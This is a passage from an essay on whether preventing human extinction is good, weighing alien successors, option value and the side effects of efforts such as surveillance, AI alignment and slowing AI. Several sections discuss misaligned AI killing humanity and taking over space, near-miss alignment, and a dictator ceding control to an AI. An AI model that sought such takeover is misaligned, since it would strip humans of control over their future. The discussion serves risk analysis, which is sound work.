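Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect some other life to survive most causes of human extinction, apart from cosmic disasters, certain kinds of nanotechnology and misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours). *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* estimates that Earth will stay habitable for another one to two billion years, which would leave surviving life plenty of time to evolve, and suggests that life may tend to become more intelligent. If so, another species might eventually settle space, and our extinction would only delay that settlement. But only one species has developed advanced technology in the half-billion years or so since complex animals appeared. Even that case is weak evidence of how likely such a development was, because any species able to ask the question must live on a planet where it happened.

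Extraterrestrials might also reach our region. We see no sign of them, despite the great number of planets. If intelligent life is extremely rare, the region would probably stay empty without us. But DiGiovanni notes that under models by Robin Hanson and Lukas Finnveden, others would likely settle it.

The essay on cosmic resources uses models by Finnveden and Tristan Cook to estimate how much of the space we could settle would be settled by others if we didn't. Its best guess is 84%, and its conservative figure is 64%. Both figures depend on evidential decision theory, a disputed theory of rational choice. Suppose the universe is so large that it contains exact copies of us, who will choose whatever we choose. On this theory, our choice is evidence about theirs, so we should also count what happens in their regions. Crowded universes contain more copies of us and therefore get more weight.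 According to causal decision theory, we should count only what our own choice brings about. Crowded universes then lose their extra weight, and most of our region would probably stay empty if we died out.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect other civilisations to be worse than ours by our standards. Our preferences after long reflection probably depend on human culture and brains, so our descendants are more likely than aliens to share them. Several readers of an early draft disagreed because they thought their own preferences after reflection would not depend on anything specifically human.

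DiGiovanni finds evidence both for and against humans having better values than aliens that might settle space. Humans have extended moral concern from their own tribes to all of humanity, and partly to animals. They have also committed genocide, built factory farms and shown more planned aggression than other primates. Similar evolutionary pressures might have given aliens similar values. Humans are the only known example of a species that might settle space, so we cannot tell whether we are better or worse than average.

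### Ana and Chris

If other civilisations would be worse than ours, pessimists have more reason to change their minds than optimists do. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give two examples. Ana thinks human settlement of space would be bad and settlement by anyone else would be worse. The possibility that others would settle space after our extinction makes preventing it look less harmful to her, and perhaps even good. Chris thinks human settlement would be good. The possibility of successors gives him more reason to prevent extinction if they would be bad, but less reason if they would be good, though not as good as us.

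Suppose Ana expects human settlement to create 25 units of good and 75 of bad, while Chris expects 75 of good and 25 of bad. Ana therefore values it at −50 and Chris at +50. Both think there is a 40% chance that humans would have successors who also create 100 units of good and bad combined, though perhaps with a smaller share of good. The numbers are invented, but the table follows Brauner and Grosse-Holz's derivation.

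| Successors' ratio of good to bad | Value of preventing extinction for Ana | For Chris | For someone torn equally between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| No successors | −50 | +50 | 0 |
| Same as ours | −30 | +30 | 0 |
| A third of ours | −18 | +50 | +16 |
| A ninth of ours | −13 | +70 | +29 |

In the third row, Ana expects the successors to create 10 units of good and 90 of bad, for a value of −80. A 40% chance of this is worth −32, so preventing extinction is worth −50 + 32 = −18. Chris expects them to create 50 of each, so their value to him is zero. Someone torn equally between the two views had no reason to prevent extinction before, but now has one.

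This depends on the successors being worse than us. If they were just like us, Ana and Chris would both have less at stake, and the person torn between them would still have no reason to prefer either outcome. The effect would also be smaller if aliens filled space with things we neither like nor dislike, because their civilisation would then contain less good and less bad.

### How much worse successors would have to be

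Although successors make extinction look worse to Ana, she still prefers it to survival in every row. DiGiovanni gives a condition for when a pessimist should change sides. Let *p* now stand for the chance that successors settle space after our extinction, instead of the chance of extinction itself. If human settlement is worth −*H* and theirs would be *x* times as bad, survival is worth −*H* and extinction is worth −*pxH*. Preventing extinction is therefore good only if

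*x* > 1/*p*.

If *p* is 0.4, successors have to be more than 2.5 times as bad as we would be. DiGiovanni cites Brauner and Grosse-Holz's guess of 0.3, which raises the threshold to about 3.3 times.

Successors of the same size could not be 2.5 times as bad as the −50 Ana assigns to human settlement. At worst, they would create 100 units of bad and no good, which is only twice as bad. A mild pessimist, who values human settlement at −5, would change sides if the successors were worse than −12.5. If the successors' ratio of good to bad were a third of ours, this person would value their settlement at about −54. The argument is therefore much more likely to persuade people who were nearly undecided than people who expect the human future to be terrible.

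Successors who started late might also settle less space. If they settled a share *f* of the space we would have settled, and *x* measures how bad they are per region settled, the condition becomes *x* > 1/(*pf*). With *p* at 0.4, *x* must exceed 5 if they settle half as much space as we would have, and 25 if they settle a tenth as much.

Delay alone may not raise the threshold much for a new species on Earth. Ord estimates that the reachable universe shrinks by about two parts in ten billion a year. At that rate, waiting 100 million years would put only about 2% of it out of range and raise the threshold from 2.5 to about 2.55. A longer delay would matter more, especially if resources decay or other civilisations arrive first.

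The estimates of how much of our region aliens would take already combine *p* and *f*. Aliens would need to be only about 1.2 times as bad as us if they took 84% of it, and about 1.6 times as bad if they took 64%. If most of it stayed empty, as causal decision theory suggests, they would need to be more than twice as bad.

DiGiovanni doubts that the evidence supports even the simpler condition, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz do not claim that it does. We have little reason to think aliens would be several times worse than us, but with a threshold of 1.2, even a small difference could matter.

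### When AI causes the extinction

A misaligned AI that killed everyone could begin settling space immediately. In DiGiovanni's condition, *p* and *f* would then both be close to 1, so the threshold would be too. Someone who thinks human settlement would be bad should still want to prevent this kind of extinction if the AI's civilisation would be any worse than ours.

For an optimist, preventing extinction from AI may be worth more or less than preventing it from a pandemic, depending on the value of the AI civilisation that would follow. On the total view, if a pandemic would leave the universe empty, preventing it secures the 9,200 billion units of welfare that survival adds in the sample future. If an AI civilisation would be worth 4,600 billion units, preventing extinction from AI is worth only half as much. If that civilisation would be worth −9,200 billion units, preventing extinction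 from AI is worth twice as much as preventing it from a pandemic.

Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would make an AI that killed us part of humanity. But classifying the AI as human would not change how good or bad its civilisation was. Someone who thinks extinction is bad only because people suffer and die can ignore what comes afterwards. On that view, an AI that kills eight billion people is as bad as a virus that kills them in the same way.

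People often assume that the future after an AI takeover would be worthless. Sotala and Gloor (2017) describe "value extinction", in which some form of humanity may survive, but an AI shapes the future according to values that everyone alive today would consider worthless.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* challenges this assumption from the total view. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. Consciousness may therefore arise fairly easily in complex minds. Most theories of consciousness also do not require biology. An AI with a strange goal might enjoy achieving it, just as a person might enjoy owning a luxury watch.

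The essay also doubts that the AI's goals would be random, since developers train AI systems largely on human data, though it acknowledges that a system can learn human concepts without sharing human preferences. And few people are total utilitarians. People breed huge numbers of animals for food, and most would rather preserve natural habitats than replace them with something that might contain more welfare. The essay concludes that it is unclear which civilisation would be better on the total view.

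These are good reasons not to assume that an AI civilisation would be worthless, but they do not show that it would be about as good as ours. Paul Christiano compares a misaligned AI to an automated PepsiCo that spreads through the universe maximising something like profit. Even if its workers were conscious, it might not try to make them happy. If deliberate efforts to create happiness matter most, as Brauner and Grosse-Holz think, even a small minority of humans who make such efforts could give our civilisation a large advantage. They expect that, on nearly all moral views, space settlement inspired by human values would be better than settlement by an AI with arbitrary values.

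The comparison is closer for someone who cares only about suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* gives made-up scores to a typical rogue AI and an AI inspired by human values.

| Source of suffering | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Robot workers and parts of software that can suffer | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
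| Strange or extreme projects | −10 | – |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | – | −100 |
| Sadism | – | −15 |
| Wild animals and simulated nature | – | −3.2 |
| Ways of making the universe larger or longer-lasting | −100 | −70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | – | +50 |
| Total | −210 | −228.2 |

On these scores, the rogue AI causes about 0.92 times as much suffering as humans would, so preventing its takeover would be slightly bad on a view that counts only suffering. But changing the score for simulations that people value from −100 to −80 would reverse the result. DiGiovanni, who refers readers to this essay, also concludes, but only tentatively, that misaligned AI would cause slightly less suffering than humans.

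An AI would probably have less empathy than people do, because it would lack some of the things that produced human empathy, such as parenting. But if its goal were simple, like making paperclips, it might need few conscious minds once its factories were running. Human goals require more variety, so pursuing them would probably involve more minds that can suffer.

The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks the worst outcomes may come from an AI whose goals are close to human ones but slightly wrong. For example, an AI designed to create happy simulated people might leave out details to save computing power, and so produce people with severe mental disorders. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would have no reason to create such people.

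### Rescuing others

Suffering may already exist elsewhere, whether or not any successor follows us, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that our descendants might be able to relieve it. They suggest, for instance, that we might come to care about something very abundant, such as the basic processes of physics, but they expect most of the value to come from discoveries we cannot yet imagine. DiGiovanni considers the more familiar possibility that extraterrestrials are suffering and that an advanced civilisation might be able to help them with little effort.

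They make their estimate from the standpoint of someone who cares only about reducing bad things. They guess a 20% chance that the universe is already full of things we would care about. If it is, they assume that altruists would spend 25% of their resources on reducing existing harm, so in expectation 5% of altruistic resources would go to this. They combine this figure with their 40-to-1 ratio of altruistic to anti-altruistic spending, and assume that a given amount of resources can relieve as much harm as it can create.

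For every unit of resources that creates harm, there are then 40 altruistic units, and 5% of those, or two units, go to rescue. Survival therefore relieves twice as much harm as it creates. In the published estimate, 5% of resources go to rescue and 2.5% create harm. More precisely, the shares are about 4.9% and 2.4%, with the same ratio.

DiGiovanni accepts the other guesses but uses a ratio of at most 10 to 1. At 10 to 1, only half a unit goes to rescue for every unit that creates harm, so survival creates twice as much harm as it relieves. DiGiovanni is right that this change reverses the result. The harm created and the harm relieved are equal at 20 to 1. They would be equal at 10 to 1 if the chance that the universe is already full of things we would care about were 40% instead of 20%.

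Brauner and Grosse-Holz call their result an upper bound because altruists might run out of existing harm to relieve. A more serious problem is that the 40-to-1 ratio covers only deliberate harm. If there were as much accidental suffering, such as that of neglected digital workers, as deliberate harm, it would cancel the advantage even at that ratio.

Some attempts to help might also make things worse. DiGiovanni warns that our descendants might try to help extraterrestrials by greatly increasing the extraterrestrials' population, which could add to extreme suffering. If another civilisation would carry out similar rescues without us, only the difference between its efforts and ours counts in favour of human survival.

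## Whether survivors could decide better than we can

People who live later will make their own choices, which the forecasts so far leave out. If they found that settling space would do more harm than good, they could stay on Earth, or have so few children that humanity died out. Extinction leaves nobody to make the opposite choice. This is the option value argument, and it seems to give even someone who doubts that the future will be good a reason to keep humanity going, so that successors who know more can decide.

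Nick Bostrom and William MacAskill have both defended versions of the argument that humanity should survive so that later generations can decide whether it should continue. MacAskill wrote that if we continue to exist, "we always have the option of letting ourselves go extinct", or, perhaps more realistically, of having a much smaller population. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, quotes this remark and compares humanity to an asset. Keeping an asset has a high option value if we cannot tell whether we will need it, could not get it back after giving it up, and will be able to act on what we learn in the meantime. Humanity meets the first two conditions, because we do not know whether it will make the universe better and nobody could bring it back. Rozendal doubts that it meets the third, which requires that later generations could and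 would act on what they learned.

### A choice in two stages

Suppose someone has 60% credence in the total view, on which the sample future adds 9,200 billion units of welfare. They have 40% credence in a view that gives suffering 50 times as much weight as happiness, on which the same future takes away 20,200 billion. Assume for now that we can compare units between the two views. If nobody can change course later, survival is worth

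0.6 × 9,200 − 0.4 × 20,200 = −2,560 billion,

so extinction looks better. Now suppose that people discover early on which view is right, and can then decide whether to continue.

| Choice now | What successors discover | Choice later | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | – | – | 0 |
| Survival | The total view is right (60%) | Continue | +9,200 billion |
| Survival | The suffering-focused view is right (40%) | Continue | −20,200 billion |
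| Survival | The suffering-focused view is right (40%) | Stop | 0 |

If successors continue when the total view is right and stop when it is not, survival is worth 0.6 × 9,200 = 5,520 billion. The chance to stop adds 8,080 billion, which makes survival the better choice even for someone who expects the future to be bad on balance. Successors need not decide immediately. If a tenth of the future people had already lived before anyone worked out which view was right, the bad case would still involve a loss of 2,020 billion, but survival would be worth about 4,700 billion overall.

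Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that option value is not a separate kind of value. A perfect estimate of *S*, the expected value of survival, would already allow for whatever successors might decide, so adding option value to that estimate would count it twice. Option value is still worth considering because people estimating *S* can easily forget that their descendants will learn things.

### What successors would need

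To decide better than we could, successors would need better values than ours or a better understanding of what settling space would be like. They would also have to care enough about doing the right thing to give up the profits of expansion, and be coordinated well enough that no group started settling space on its own.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz are fairly hopeful about knowledge and coordination, and a little less so about values and unselfishness. We find some of our ancestors' moral views disgusting, and they would have felt the same about some of ours, yet every generation tends to feel sure that it is right. This is a good reason to expect that our views would change if we thought about them for longer, but a weaker reason to expect our descendants' views to be better, since values can change without improving. Rozendal also doubts that waiting will settle the moral question soon, because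 philosophers disagree deeply about population ethics.

Successors do not have to be certain, though. In the example, suppose they judge correctly 80% of the time, whichever view is right. They would sometimes end a good future and sometimes continue a bad one, but survival would still be worth 2,800 billion. It would be worse than extinction only if they judged correctly less than about 59% of the time. Successors also do not have to share our values exactly. Someone who cares only about happiness might do well to leave the decision to people who care equally about happiness, beauty and knowledge, if those people understand the universe far better than we do.

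Learning more would help survivors decide better only if they could still act on what they learned. Rozendal imagines a button that would permanently end all sentient life and that disappears after an hour. Someone does not press it because they expect future people to create more happiness than suffering. Thirty years later, scientists prove that suffering takes much less energy to produce than happiness, but the button is gone.

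Suppose that successors in the example would never end a good future but might fail to end a bad one. Survival is then worth choosing only if they have more than about a 32% chance of stopping when they should. If they are 70% likely to know enough, 70% likely to be willing and 70% likely to be able to coordinate, and these chances are independent, the chance of all three is 34%, which is just enough. At 60% each, it is only 22%. Coordination could easily be the hardest part. If a hundred independent groups were each 99% likely to hold back from settling space, there would be only a 37% chance that all of them did. Getting slightly better at all three might therefore achieve nothing, because successors who fell short on any one of them would expand anyway.

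### Why the option may be missing when it matters

These calculations assume that successors are as likely to stop a terrible future as a mildly bad one. But only thoughtful, unselfish and well-coordinated people would give up settling space for moral reasons, and if people like that did settle space, they would probably do it fairly well. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect most of the harm in the future to come from indifferent or malicious agents, such as misaligned AI, who would make a worse decision than we could make today. The 2023 post *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* collects several versions of this objection. One is that if a world's inhabitants had the ability and motivation to reflect carefully and agree to end it, the world probably wouldn't be so dystopian in the first place.

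Those who suffer may also have no say in the decision. Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, suggests that if life became inescapably bad for those in control, they could probably end it or at least avoid having descendants, although a survival instinct might hold them back. The worst lives would therefore mostly belong to beings without that power, like farmed animals today. We may not want to leave the decision to those in control if they are selfish. If they are altruistic, they would probably make life good for the powerless too, so we should want civilisation to continue anyway.

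Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate the problem with invented numbers for the value of settling space. In their example, our successors are equally likely to be indifferent to what matters or to be good. Good successors have exactly the preferences we would have after reflection. They also assume that reflection is equally likely to lead us to a suffering-focused view or to a balanced one that gives weight to creating good things.

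| View we would reach on reflection | Indifferent successors | Good successors |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering-focused | −100 | −10, or 0 if they decide not to settle space |
| Balanced | −5 | +100 |

Good successors would avoid the loss of 10, but the loss of 100 would remain. The next table shows how this affects the value of survival. Its last column shows how confident someone would have to be in the suffering-focused view to prefer extinction, if the two kinds of successor remain equally likely.

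| Who would stop when settling space is bad | Value of survival | Extinction is better if credence in the suffering-focused view exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | −3.75 | 46% |
| Only good successors | −1.25 | 49% |
| All successors | +25 | No level |

If all successors would stop when they should, the option would be worth 28.75, and survival would clearly be worth choosing. If good successors alone would do so, the option would be worth 2.5, and survival would still be slightly worse than extinction.

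This seems right about dictators and misaligned AI, but well-meaning successors could also make a terrible mistake. A decent society might build billions of digital workers, believing that they feel nothing, and learn much later that they suffer. Its future could then be bad even though it had the will to change it. But it would rarely need to die out, because people with enough power and agreement to end civilisation could usually free the workers or redesign them instead. Rozendal concludes that only a few unusual cases remain, in which wise and powerful people can see no way to improve the future except by ending it. The benefit of fixing mistakes is real, but any forecast of how well future agents will behave should already include it.

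Survivors could also lose the chance to correct a mistake. DiGiovanni warns that if people start settling space before they have thought carefully about their values, the distances between their civilisations could make it very hard for them to coordinate. A message to settlers a thousand light years away would take a thousand years to arrive, and they could ignore it. Spreading to many stars would, in practice, be irreversible, as extinction is, so the argument works only if humanity decides before then.

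Even successors who can be trusted to choose between settling space and staying at home might misuse other options. Rozendal notes that the ability to end civilisation could let a small group destroy a wonderful future. A reader of *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* similarly argues that survival brings "option disvalue", since it also keeps open the possibility of losing control and ending up in the worst kind of future. Brauner and Grosse-Holz avoid this problem by defining option value narrowly, as the value of being able to decide against settling space for altruistic reasons. Option value in this sense is very unlikely to be negative, since that would require altruistic successors to hold back in just those cases where we would want them to go ahead. But this definition leaves out the other dangers, which must still be counted somewhere in *S*.

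### An estimate of 0.07

Brauner and Grosse-Holz also modelled these considerations for someone who is 90% confident that the value of the future lies between −0.9 and 0.9, in arbitrary units. In this model, the possibility that successors will decide against settling space adds 0.07 to the expected value of survival. This option value is about a thirteenth of the interval's upper bound.

A more useful comparison for the 0.07 is what perfect successors would add by stopping every bad future and continuing every good one. If the value of the future is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, which gives the same 90% interval and an average of zero, they would raise the average to 0.25. If it follows a bell curve around zero instead, they would raise the average to about 0.22. On either assumption, 0.07 is only about 30% of what they would add.

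The estimate depends on how often successors would be wise, unselfish and coordinated enough to stop, and nobody has good evidence about that. It also assumes an interval that describes someone who has no idea whether the future will be good or bad, so the result does not apply to everyone. An optimist who is nearly certain that the future will be good gains almost nothing from the option, because successors would hardly ever need it. A gain of roughly 0.07 would make the value of survival positive for a mild pessimist who puts it at −0.05 without the option, but not for someone who puts it at −0.5.

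### Which moral views it helps most

The argument for leaving the decision to future people is most persuasive for those who are unsure which moral view is right but confident that future people will be thoughtful and kind. If they doubt that the future will be good only because they might come to accept a suffering-focused view, they can expect future people to be better informed about whether to accept it. Leaving the decision to future people does not help if the worry is that they may not be altruistic at all.

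People with settled moral views have less to gain from leaving the decision to their successors, because they do not expect successors to discover anything important about morality. Successors could still learn new facts. Someone who is sure that only suffering matters might want to leave the decision to people who knew whether the universe already contains suffering they could relieve. But this person would also have to expect those people to share enough of their values to use the information well. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that this argument, like their case for optimism about future agents, is weaker for people with very unusual values.

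One reader of *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* has this worry even about futures in which people reflect carefully. People might accept enormous risks of suffering for enormous happiness, endorse harsh retribution, or value free will more than preventing harm. The reader thinks the option value argument works best when the options kept open are one's own, and compares relying on humanity to letting machines that want to fill the universe with paperclips reflect on what colour the paperclips should be. This objection is too pessimistic for someone whose values are close to the average, but it is a fair reply to anyone who offers the argument to a committed negative utilitarian.

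Lukas Gloor, whom the post quotes, criticises people who think that even a 1% to 20% credence in views that value creating good things makes preventing extinction a top priority. The table above shows why someone might think so. If all successors would stop when they should, survival is better than extinction for anyone with any credence in the balanced view. But if only good successors would stop, one needs a credence of more than 51%. Gloor argues that this reasoning leaves suffering-focused concerns to be addressed only in futures where careful and compassionate people are in charge and need the least help. He expects most suffering to come from events that pass a point of no return before such people can prevent them.

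Gloor nevertheless thinks that option value makes preventing extinction considerably more important. Even after long reflection, people might still find ways to reduce suffering, or discover that failing to act carries greater risks than we now think. They might also come to favour creating good things partly because the future turned out to offer more of them than we can now foresee. Gloor thinks anyone with a reasonably large credence in views that value creating good things should take these possibilities seriously, but that they aren't enough to make preventing extinction a top priority for everyone else.

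On views that judge outcomes by welfare, the ability to correct mistakes is valuable only if people are likely enough to use it well. Preventing extinction is also only one way to keep options open. Postponing space settlement until people have had time to reflect would preserve a choice that they could not easily get back, and so would preventing a permanent dictatorship or a takeover by AI. In futures where humanity survives anyway, these other efforts could determine whether anyone is still able to choose.

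## How the means of averting extinction change the future that survives

Any effort to lower the risk of extinction also changes other things. A treaty between rival powers and a worldwide police force might each prevent the same engineered pandemic, but they would leave different people in charge and make different disasters likely later. In the formula, *K* stands for all these side effects, and it can easily be large enough to decide whether an effort does good.

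### Survival multiplied by flourishing

*Supplement* (MacAskill 2026) describes a model that MacAskill and Philip Trammell developed in 2025, which puts side effects on the same scale as survival. In this model, *S* is the chance that humanity survives this century (1 − *p* in the formula) and no longer the value of the future. *F*, for flourishing, is the expected value of the future if humanity survives. Extinction has a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1, so our prospects are worth *S* × *F*.

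Humanity counts here as failing to survive if something happens by 2100 that practically guarantees a future whose value is within a thousandth of zero. An AI takeover that fills space with worthless structures therefore lowers *S*, while an s-risk lowers *F*.

Suppose an effort changes the chance of survival by Δ*S* and the value of the surviving future by Δ*F*. Our prospects are then worth

(*S* + Δ*S*) × (*F* + Δ*F*) = *SF* + *F*Δ*S* + *S*Δ*F* + Δ*S*Δ*F*.

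When both changes are small, the last term is tiny, so

change in value ≈ *F* × Δ*S* + *S* × Δ*F*.

MacAskill's illustrative figures are 0.8 for *S* and 0.1 for *F*. With these figures, raising *S* by one percentage point adds 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. A fall in *F* of only 1.25%, or 0.00125, cancels this gain by subtracting 0.8 × 0.00125 = 0.001. The percentage would be the same for any positive *F*, because one percentage point is 1.25% of 0.8.

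In the sample future, survival adds 9,200 billion units of welfare, so raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% adds an expected 92 billion. The effort would do no good overall if it also turned about 2.8 billion of the good lives into terrible ones, which would raise the share of terrible lives from 2% to only about 2.3%.

MacAskill assumes that *F* is positive. If *F* is −0.1, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point lowers expected value by 0.001, so an effort that does this is good overall only if it also raises *F* by more than about 0.00125. Raising *F* is good whether *F* is positive or negative, because it makes a good future better or a bad one less bad.

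On MacAskill's figures, raising *F* by one percentage point adds eight times as much value as raising *S* by one percentage point. MacAskill guesses that work on *F* is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on *S*, but 10 to 100 times harder, and concludes that the two deserve at least comparable priority. The guess about difficulty is the least certain.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects the view that nearly every future would be either almost worthless or almost as good as possible, partly because different groups may end up dividing the universe's resources. If one group used its share well and another wasted its own, the future's value would fall somewhere in the middle, and an effort that shifted resources from one group to the other could change that value by any amount. If nearly every future were at one of the two extremes, small changes in *F* would matter less,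 because we could concentrate on avoiding the worthless futures.

### Who gains power and which dangers grow

The next table gives the likely side effects of seven ways to prevent extinction if each works roughly as intended.

| Means | Who holds power afterwards | Whose values gain | Other catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad cooperation and peace | States that can make and keep agreements | Those of people willing to compromise | War and arms races become less likely |
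| Targeted biosecurity | Mostly the same people as before | Little change | Smaller pandemics become less likely |
| Refuges | Whoever gets a place | Those of the people inside | The disaster still happens, and survivors have to rebuild |
| Global surveillance | Whoever runs the system | Those of its rulers | Attacks become less likely, permanent tyranny more likely |
| AI alignment | Whoever chooses the AI's goals | Those people's | Takeover by an indifferent AI becomes less likely, a near miss perhaps more likely |
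| Slowing AI | Depends on who else slows down | Those of people who would otherwise have no time to be heard | Accidents become less likely, but cures and other benefits come later |
| Centralising AI | One government or project | Its own | Races become less likely, coups more likely |

Most extinction risks come from technologies that would let one person or group start a disaster, so preventing them takes coordination. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect this coordination to have good side effects. They think a more peaceful and stable society would make wiser decisions in general and would avoid many of the worst futures without extinction, since those probably involve war and arms races. Narrower projects, such as monitoring for new pathogens, can also build trust by making countries feel less threatened. But these projects' effects on peace are weaker and less certain, even though they may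 reduce extinction risk more per dollar because fewer people work on them.

DiGiovanni agrees that these benefits count in favour of preventing extinction, but replies that someone who mainly wants more cooperation should promote it directly. The benefits of cooperation also go mainly to those with enough power to take part in it. Peaceful, well-organised countries run most of today's factory farms, so cooperation between powerful people does not guarantee that they will treat powerless beings well.

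Targeted biosecurity has the smallest side effects. MacAskill notes that a single company, foundation or country can stockpile protective equipment or subsidise far-UVC lighting, which kills germs in the air. These measures require no new authority over anyone, so they should leave *F* roughly unchanged. Whether someone welcomes that will depend on whether they expect the future to be good or bad.

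A single actor can also build a bunker, but it saves humanity only after nearly everyone else has died. The people inside may be there because of their wealth or office, and their habits and beliefs would shape every later generation. If their descendants could expect a future half as good as ours, each percentage point that a bunker adds to the chance of survival would be worth half as much as a point gained by stopping the pandemic.

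The largest gains in *S* might come from methods that are dangerous in other ways. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom suggests that civilisation will almost certainly be devastated at some level of technology unless it changes how it governs itself. He imagines that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make from common materials. A few murderous people among billions could then destroy city after city. Preventing this would require far more powerful preventive policing and global government than exist now.

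Suppose such a system raised *S* from 0.8 to 0.9. With *F* at 0.1, it would be worth having if there were a 10% chance that its rulers turned it into a permanent tyranny worth nothing, but not if the chance were 12%. (MacAskill's model counts a worthless tyranny as a failure to survive, but the total is the same.) If the tyranny were worth −0.1, the chance would have to be below 6%. The result depends heavily on whether Bostrom's hypothesis is true, because if surveillance raised *S* only to 0.81, even a 2% chance of a worthless tyranny would be too high.

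### Making AI safer, slower or more centralised

Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, says that a decade ago, people who give great weight to the far future often concentrated on events that would kill everyone, whereas now they worry more about a few people using AI to seize power. One reason Hutchinson suggests is that AI systems have turned out to understand human goals better than many expected, which makes an AI with completely alien goals seem less likely. Another is that AI progress has been too fast for governments to keep up with, but slow enough for ambitious people to see what they would gain by controlling a superintelligence.

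In a comment on the essay, MacAskill argued that AI safety is about who guides the future, not whether there will be one. MacAskill thinks that even if AI takes power from humanity, humans will more likely than not (perhaps 80% likely) still exist after 2100. Our civilisation uses about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, so even a slight motive to keep some humans alive would be enough for AI to do so. One reader replied that there are compelling arguments for expecting extinction after a takeover. Whether or not humans survived, an AI civilisation would probably follow, so alignment mostly changes the quality of the future.

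If an AI reliably does what its controllers want, whether it does good depends on what they want. Dictatorships have often ended when the dictator died, and Hutchinson warns that advanced AI might let rulers live indefinitely. Hutchinson is unsure how much weight to give this, because new technologies have also repeatedly overturned balances of power. MacAskill surveyed people at a summit on existential security in February 2026, and the 16 who answered ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power as the top priority, ahead of misaligned AI and well ahead of biological risks. The sample is too small to show much more than that some specialists take the problem very seriously.

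The two dangers can also make each other more likely. Another reader of Hutchinson's essay suggested that a dictator might hand more and more control to an AI to stay in power, which would make it easier for the AI to take over. If so, putting one government or company in charge of AI development could make a takeover more likely even though it ended the race between developers.

Alignment work can also make the world worse if it produces a near miss, meaning an AI whose goals are close to ours but slightly wrong, and which creates many minds that suffer. Suppose alignment work prevents four takeovers by an indifferent AI, each of which would have led to a civilisation worth nothing. If three of the cases end in ordinary survival, worth 0.1 each, and the fourth ends in a near miss worth −0.3, the work has achieved nothing overall. Nobody knows how common near misses would be, but even rare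 ones would matter if they were bad enough.

MacAskill recommends choosing an AI's goals so that it would produce a good future even if people lost control of it. This would raise the value of some futures that most people consider lost. However, it means giving the AI goals that resemble ours, and such goals are the most likely to lead to near misses, in which the AI gets the goals slightly wrong. The recommendation therefore seems safest for goals that do little harm when this happens, such as leaving people free to decide for themselves.

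Slowing AI down gives people time to work on these problems, but they disagree about when to do it. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* of April 2026, one participant wanted an immediate pause so that people could learn how to make AI systems give competent moral advice instead of flattery. The opportunity to do this might disappear once the systems were in use. Moorhouse replied that a pause might be ten times as useful once AI was capable enough to help with the research, and preferred an international pause in two years to one now. But Moorhouse also thought that a world about to agree on a pause would be better than the actual one, and that arguing over the date might make any pause less likely. Waiting depends on the more capable systems being safe enough to help and on countries still being able to agree to a pause.

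If only one country slows its AI research, its rivals gain power. In October 2026 Forethought published an argument by Avi Parrack that the United States could slow its frontier AI research and still keep its lead over China, because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI. If he is right, the United States can gain some safety without giving up its lead. Whether that also makes the future better depends on what it does with the lead. A slowdown that many countries joined would do more to keep power divided.

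### Catastrophes short of extinction

A pandemic or nuclear war is much more likely to kill hundreds of millions of people than to kill everyone. Work against these risks therefore mostly prevents disasters that humanity would recover from. Brauner and Grosse-Holz roughly estimate that this adds about half as much long-term value as preventing extinction itself.

Suppose smaller disasters are ten times as likely as extinction, and the same work prevents an equal share of both. If each smaller disaster destroyed just 5% of the future's value on average, preventing them would add half as much value as preventing extinction.

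The damage could last even after people had rebuilt. Survivors of a war might rush to develop AI while competing for scarce resources, and make mistakes that nobody could later correct. Their values might also be worse. Nick Beckstead has argued that recent moral and political progress is unusual by historical standards, so a society that started again would probably do less well. We do not understand what drives this progress, so we cannot be confident that it would resume. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think these effects would be bad on most moral views, including those that give priority to suffering. Their estimate leaves out misaligned AI, which they consider more likely to kill everyone than to cause a disaster of this kind.

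DiGiovanni objects that many people choose to work on extinction because they think smaller disasters matter far less in the long run, and then defend that work by citing the smaller disasters it prevents. The people most efficient at preventing extinction are probably not the most efficient at preventing other catastrophes. AI alignment, which DiGiovanni regards as the leading cause in the field, does little about pandemics or nuclear war. DiGiovanni adds that a global catastrophe might make humanity slightly less likely to settle space, which would be good in the view of anyone who expects settlement to cause extreme suffering. DiGiovanni still thinks that preventing the catastrophes most likely to damage cooperation is promising on suffering-focused views.

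The efficiency objection is a good one, but it concerns priority. A vaccine programme started to prevent extinction still prevents ordinary pandemics, and these benefits belong in *K* whatever the motive. If the estimate is right, an effort that raises the chance of the sample future by one percentage point is worth 138 billion units on the total view, instead of 92 billion. A pessimist who accepts that smaller catastrophes make the future worse should also add some benefit. But if that benefit is only half as large as the harm they see in survival, the effort is still bad on balance, and it becomes good only for people who were already close to neutral.

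### Which worlds an extra effort saves

The value of preventing extinction also depends on what the world was like when it nearly ended. Trammell (2018) points out in *Which World Gets Saved* that even if the future is good on average, the futures that a particular effort saves may not be. Violence may keep declining until humanity is at peace, or people may always be prone to world wars and mass torture. An asteroid is equally likely to hit a peaceful world or a violent one, so deflecting it saves worlds of average quality. But nuclear war is more likely in a violent world, so preventing one disproportionately saves violent worlds.

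MacAskill gives numbers for a similar case, in which the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. The last two rows of the table below show two efforts that each lower the overall risk of existential catastrophe from 20% to 19%.

| | Well-run world | Badly run world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the future if humanity survives | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
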